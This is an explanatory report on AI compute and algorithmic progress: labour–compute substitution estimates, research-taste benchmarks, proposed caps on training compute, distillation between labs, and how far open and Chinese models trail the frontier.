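In this model, efficiency would keep improving even if research compute stopped growing, but no longer exponentially. If β is 1 and efficiency was rising 3.5× a year when compute stopped growing, efficiency would be 2.25 times its starting level after one year and about 7 times after five, compared with 525 times after five years on the old trend. But the model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, so it rules out by assumption that more or better researchers could make up for a lack of chips.

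### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, let both inputs matter. They write research effort F as a function of research compute K and labour L:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing company will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. More labour can make up for a lack of compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort no matter how much labour the company adds.

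The difference is enormous if AI makes research labour abundant. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and labour increases 1,000-fold while compute stays the same:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu then ask when AI that does AI research would cause explosive growth. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows with efficiency. They assume efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. With φ that high, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

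To estimate σ, they compared compute per employee with the relative price of labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

But researchers may need a certain number of experiments near frontier size rather than a certain amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu define this number as

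x × research compute / training compute

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. A company that has 100 times more research compute, but also trains models with 100 times more compute, can run no more of these experiments than before.

The price of a FLOP fell, but a frontier-sized experiment takes so many more FLOP than before that its cost rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily use more staff instead. When compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, the estimate of σ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

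The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The estimate of 2.58 is also doubtful, because if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

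### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

The same uncertainty affects the debate about whether automated research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Forecasters often use the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a faster one. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

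In the Epoch AI essay, Ho argues that these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. Many are based on efficiency improving 3× a year, while Ho's best guess is 10×, which would imply higher returns. But they also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research effort, and correcting this lowers the returns. Ho doubts there will be an explosion because compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year at around 15 percent. Better data could be a way around the bottleneck. For instance, automated researchers might build much better reinforcement learning tasks without larger runs.

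Forethought gives another reason to distrust any forecast based on past rates of progress. If methods become worth finding only at certain scales, a freeze at 10^27 FLOP would limit researchers to the methods worth finding at that scale. There could be many more or far fewer of these than there were at 10^18 FLOP.

AI could also loosen the limit by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this with eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as fine-tuning and selecting pretraining data. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt at each task is the baseline. A model that takes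 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2×.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3×, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15× to 4.37×. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent trend held for a year, a given number of chips would accomplish as much on these tasks as 16 times that number does now.

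Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with little compute, but not at going far beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. Most combined or tuned published techniques, and none contained a structurally new component. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this isn't a weakness of the models alone.

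Another of their experiments comes close to directly testing whether labour can replace compute. They made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for much longer between experiments, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 and total costs by 53 percent. The interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

These tasks differ greatly from frontier research. At 40 percent utilisation, 40 hours on an H100 provides about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute in GPT-6 Astra's training run. The tasks also have fast, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12× to 0.54×, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

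More importantly, TasteVal does not test whether a model can use small runs to predict which methods will work in a very large one. This ability corresponds to x in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and their pessimistic result assumes that AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. If AI learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests, x would rise, and the same chips would support more useful experiments even if labour could never replace chips. The argument over automated research therefore depends largely on this ability, which nobody has measured well.

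When Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend in research judgement to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, the probability of an intelligence explosion driven by better judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as in their small tasks.

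### Caps on training runs

These disagreements affect how long a legal limit on training compute would hold back AI. A draft international agreement that Scher and others published in 2025 would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest runs of 2026. Developers under the cap would need a 1,000-fold efficiency gain to match today's largest models:

| Efficiency gain per year at the capped size | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
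|---|---|
| 10× (Ho's best guess for recent progress) | 3 years |
| 3× (the draft agreement's figure) | 6 years |
| 1.57× (Patel and Han's grid) | 15 years |

Progress of 3× a year would erode the cap fairly quickly, so the draft also restricts AI research. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on training runs getting larger, progress under a cap would be slower and restrictions on research less necessary. Gundlach and colleagues likewise expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers would lose the extra benefit that scale-dependent methods bring in larger runs, and would find such methods harder to discover.

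The case for relying on a cap alone is weaker if much of the progress comes from data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 2 trillion tokens, so developers could filter their data very strictly without repeating text. They could also use existing, larger models to generate training data or as teacher models, unless the agreement prevented it. Scher's list of ways to verify research restrictions includes checking training data for prohibited improvements.

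A cap on the size of each training run would still let total compute grow. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the number of frontier-sized experiments rises if research compute grows while training runs stay the same size. If research compute tripled each year, a company could run 27 times as many of these experiments after three years. Companies still couldn't find methods that help only above the cap, but they could more easily find methods that work below it. To make experiments scarce, governments would have to limit the total number of chips as well.

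If AI systems become good enough at choosing experiments, even a limit on total chips would slow progress less, which strengthens the case for restricting research directly. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. About half the innovations in Barnett's sample required less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. AI systems that do research would also be easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

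The AI 2040 proposal takes the opposite approach, letting training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because the gains from good methods depend on scale, and larger runs make them easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might need only a hundredth as much compute as an LSTM at today's scale, and somebody would probably notice.

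## Who can compete at the frontier

How much compute a company needs depends on its aim. Building the world's most capable model takes far more than staying a few months behind it, and offering last year's capability at a low price takes very little. In 2025, several Chinese companies stayed within months of the leaders with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5. Whether followers can keep this up depends on how much of the leaders' advantage they can copy.

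### What each aim costs

A company that wants to lead in 2026 needs a final training run of about 10^27 FLOP. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, this takes about 350 million chip-hours and would cost about $1 billion at $3 an hour. But leading developers use most of their compute for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated the total that five of them were using in December 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips:

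| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

A million H100s running all year at 40 percent utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for twelve training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers.

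These totals are growing quickly; OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still expand by taking a larger share. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

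Leading developers also need expert data and staff. Companies that sell expert examples and reinforcement learning environments together earn billions of dollars a year, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*. No developer has published how much of that it pays. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs.

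Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, follows the frontier, and its spending is well documented. In the year to June 2025, it spent $216 million on research and development compute from outside suppliers, about an eighth of it on final runs. At the prices that Denain and Wu assume, $216 million buys about 10^26 FLOP. Training its GLM-4.7 model, released in December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $10 million. Following the frontier therefore costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but only a small part of that is for the final run. Salaries, data and Z.ai's own hardware are extra, and its later models may have cost more.

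A company that only wants last year's capability can start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it on a stronger model's answers. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $2,000 at the same prices. Generating the answers costs extra, and other companies have already paid to train both the stronger model and the open-weight one.

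The results depend on the size of the student:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH, but it has learned little on GPQA, where guessing earns 25 percent. Even so, small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

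### The case for concentration

If developers can judge some methods only in very large runs, few companies can judge them. A single test a tenth the size of a frontier run takes about as much compute as Z.ai's entire research budget for the year could buy. Z.ai can still train good models at its own scale, where useful tests are far smaller, but it is hard for the company to move up to the leaders' scale without relying on methods that others have already tested there.

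Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than smaller ones. This can happen even when everyone uses the same design. The Transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute than the LSTM's, so a tenfold lead in compute gives a larger advantage after the whole industry switches from LSTMs to Transformers.

More recently adopted methods seem to favour the largest companies less. If the gain from mixtures of experts grows as slowly with compute as Krajewski and colleagues estimate, a company with 100 times a rival's compute would get only about a third more from the method.

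Expert data favours large companies because a set of worked examples costs the same to make whether a thousand people or a billion use the resulting model. Z.ai's sales have reportedly reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter post *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026). Anthropic's were approaching $45 billion by May 2026. Spending $1 billion a year on data would take all of Z.ai's revenue but only about 2 percent of Anthropic's.

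Having many users may also help a company improve its models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Lambert, Interconnects, 2026) describes reinforcement learning directly from user feedback as a possible advantage for companies that serve their own closed models. But a company needs enough chips to serve those users. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026).

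Ho adds that the leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research. If this effect becomes large, the capability gap between leaders and followers could widen even if the ratio of their compute stays the same.

### How followers save on research

Followers can learn from papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from the leaders' products. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several companies followed with their own within months. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

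Knowing which ideas failed also saves compute. In the earlier example of a ladder of test runs, a follower that learned which five ideas had reached the last stage could skip the small and medium tests, saving 0.4 of a final run's compute. If it also knew which of the five worked, it could skip most of the large tests, which took another 0.5.

If followers save this much, final runs should take up a larger share of their research spending. Denain and Wu found this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but Z.ai evidently still needs to run many experiments. This is plausible because papers and rumours seldom include all the settings that make a method work.

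Copying also helps the leaders. DeepSeek published its methods for compressing a model's memory of earlier text and for reinforcement learning, and richer companies can use them. Copying offsets a follower's compute disadvantage only if the follower gains more from other companies' ideas than the leaders do. Even a follower that knew the full recipe on the day a model came out might need three months to train its own version, while the leaders moved on. Ho doubts that copied ideas alone can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

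### Whether followers copy the leaders' data

Dwarkesh Patel proposed a different explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026. Epoch AI had just reported that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months. Patel argues that followers can catch up so quickly because data drives most progress and is easy to copy. Anyone can query a leading model through its public interface and train on the answers, but the answers don't reveal the model's hyperparameters, architectural details or training tricks. Patel reasons that if these drove most progress, catching up would be harder than it has been.

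One weakness of Patel's argument is that followers can learn training methods from papers and from people they hire from competitors, or invent their own, so they could catch up quickly even if methods mattered more than data. Another is that a public interface gives access to only some of the data. A follower can collect a model's solutions to problems, but it cannot recover the trillions of tokens of filtered text used in pretraining. The argument is therefore more convincing for post-training.

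Lambert has disagreed with Dwarkesh Patel on two points. In a comment on Patel's website, he objected to the essay's emphasis on how much less data people need than models do. He thought researchers would do better to build on the strengths of current methods than to dwell on this weakness. He did not dispute the claim about distillation in that comment.

Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and that it only extended the post-training with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3, but it outperformed Kimi K3 on many benchmarks and leading American models on some. In August, Interconnects argued that distillation is not the main reason for such results, because a company cannot distil environments, the systems that run them at scale or the algorithms that combine them.

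Lambert gives several other reasons why Chinese developers keep up:

- They release models within days of finishing them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months.
- They concentrate on fewer uses, such as coding, and the main GLM models handle only text.
- They probably care slightly more about public benchmarks, which affect Z.ai's share price.
- American data companies sell to Chinese developers, possibly including many of the same environments that the American leaders use.
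- Z.ai's researchers are very good, and many come from nearby Tsinghua University.

The claim about data companies relies partly on rumour, and Lambert is unsure how large this trade is. If it is large, Patel could be right that data explains the fast catch-up but wrong about how followers get it. Buying environments and running reinforcement learning in them costs much more than collecting a competitor's answers, so following would cost more than Patel's argument implies.

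### Distillation between competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. According to Fudan University (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, and called them "distillation attacks" that threatened American national security. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it competes with all three companies.

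Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way. That is 25 times as many as needed to pass on R1's reasoning, but less than half a percent of the text on which Reflection AI pretrained Beam. Those tokens could still matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less data. Ho quotes Lambert as saying that they could "meaningfully improve" a model at that stage. DeepSeek and Moonshot together made only about 3 million exchanges. A reader summarised Lambert's view as being that DeepSeek's use was negligible and that the effect on Chinese developers was real but mixed.

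Z.ai was not among the accused. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text and a model can learn to do this from it.

American companies also distill competitors' models. In a 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which quotes the exchange, says most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent.

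Distillation improves efficiency more on some tests than on others. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest smaller gains. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, although GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for much of a tenfold gap in compute, but not all of it.

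### How far behind followers are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched the score of today's best open model. Since many leading open models are Chinese, this is also a rough measure of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Epoch AI found that the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.

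*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

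Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a gap that widens as the leaders move ahead and narrows as open developers catch up. On its composite of four benchmarks, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024.

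The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026), found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

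The longest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from private benchmarks, whose questions are not freely available. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) collects about 110 cases from 17 benchmarks in which an open model reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

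| Source | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Same, best American open model | 6 months |
| AISI | 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry and Lee | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
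| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that open developers fit their models to public benchmarks more closely than the leaders do. They may fail to remove test questions from their training data, or choose methods that raise scores on those tests. Lambert says that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap between open models and the leaders' models is even larger on real work, because developers train on tasks that are easy to check, and such tasks also make good benchmarks. Large companies with many business customers also see more of the problems that benchmarks leave out.

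Comparing release dates also understates the lead. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately. The measured lag is three months, but the follower is six months behind in what it can build. Lambert thinks this difference in release times is probably the largest reason Chinese models seem so close, and that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in house.

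The lag measures how long ago the leaders' models were as capable as followers' models are now. Epoch AI gives the average gap as four months or 8 points, and describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Followers could therefore take longer than four months to match the leaders' current models, even if they improve as fast as the leaders did.

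Other biases make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and those companies' faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could help its models. Closed models also get more chances to set a record by luck, because testers usually run more of them. These biases could explain some of the difference between four months and ten, but they don't affect the point about release dates.

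### Developers at equal compute

The lag in months does not show who uses compute best. A rough comparison is possible with Epoch AI's table of scores, which includes estimates of training compute for some models:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
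| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |

The first six models used nearly the same compute, and their scores differ by less than 6 points, or about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so their order is not reliable. Z.ai's score rose by 3 points in under three months with no increase in estimated compute. The gaps between developers at a given scale are therefore not much larger than the gains one developer can make in a few months.

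More compute did not guarantee a much better model. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute as Qwen3, released the same month, and scored less than 2 points higher. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much as Grok 4 and scored higher than both. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. All the figures also leave out any teacher model's compute, which makes followers that distil look more efficient than they are. gpt-oss-120b may be a poor guide to OpenAI's efficiency, since the company has little reason to put its best methods into a model it gives away.

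The lag also gives a rough estimate of the followers' efficiency. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3× to 10×, the leaders' effective compute grows 15× to 50× a year. A four-month lag then equals a 2.5-fold to 3.7-fold gap in effective compute. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' training compute must therefore use it about three or four times as efficiently, which fits Ho's view of what distillation can do. The nine-month lag on the private benchmarks equals an 8-fold to 19-fold gap, so the same follower would have little or no advantage in efficiency. Whether followers appear to make up for their lack of compute thus depends largely on which benchmarks one trusts.

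### If the leaders published less or blocked distillation

Followers have kept up with frontier developers even though those developers publish little about their methods. Followers also learn from one another, since companies such as DeepSeek release papers and weights. If the leaders stopped publishing altogether, followers would probably progress somewhat more slowly, but knowledge would still spread as researchers changed jobs and data companies sold to several customers.

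Distillation is hard to block. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding the reasoning its Gemini models write before answering. Lambert later pointed to a paper with simple methods for recovering hidden reasoning from frontier models, and wondered why American companies hadn't fixed the problem sooner. A developer can also close suspicious accounts, but it can't easily tell a competitor's questions from a customer's.

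Followers could also distill from open models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best of these are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. This would help most open developers far more than the one with the best open model. That developer has no better open teacher, so it would have to rely on reinforcement learning and its own data to keep up with the leaders.

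Leaders could go further and keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Followers then couldn't collect those models' answers to train on, and would know less about what was possible. But the leaders would have less money for chips unless they earned more by using the models internally than by selling wider access. Leaders have stronger reasons to restrict access as models become more useful for AI research.

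Compute may matter more than any of these measures. Suppose copying always makes a follower's compute go four times as far. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then has 40% of the leader's effective compute. If the leader's compute grows 4× a year and the follower's 2×, after two years the follower has a fortieth of the leader's compute and a tenth of its effective compute. Ho expects export controls and the slow growth of China's own chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much in the next two or three years. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and the longer-term outlook is less certain. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

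Companies that want last year's capability cheaply face a different risk, which is that other developers may stop releasing weights. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own interface. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek-R1. If Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights before 2026's best open models came out, the leading open model in December 2026 might have been Amazon's, about six months behind the frontier instead of three.
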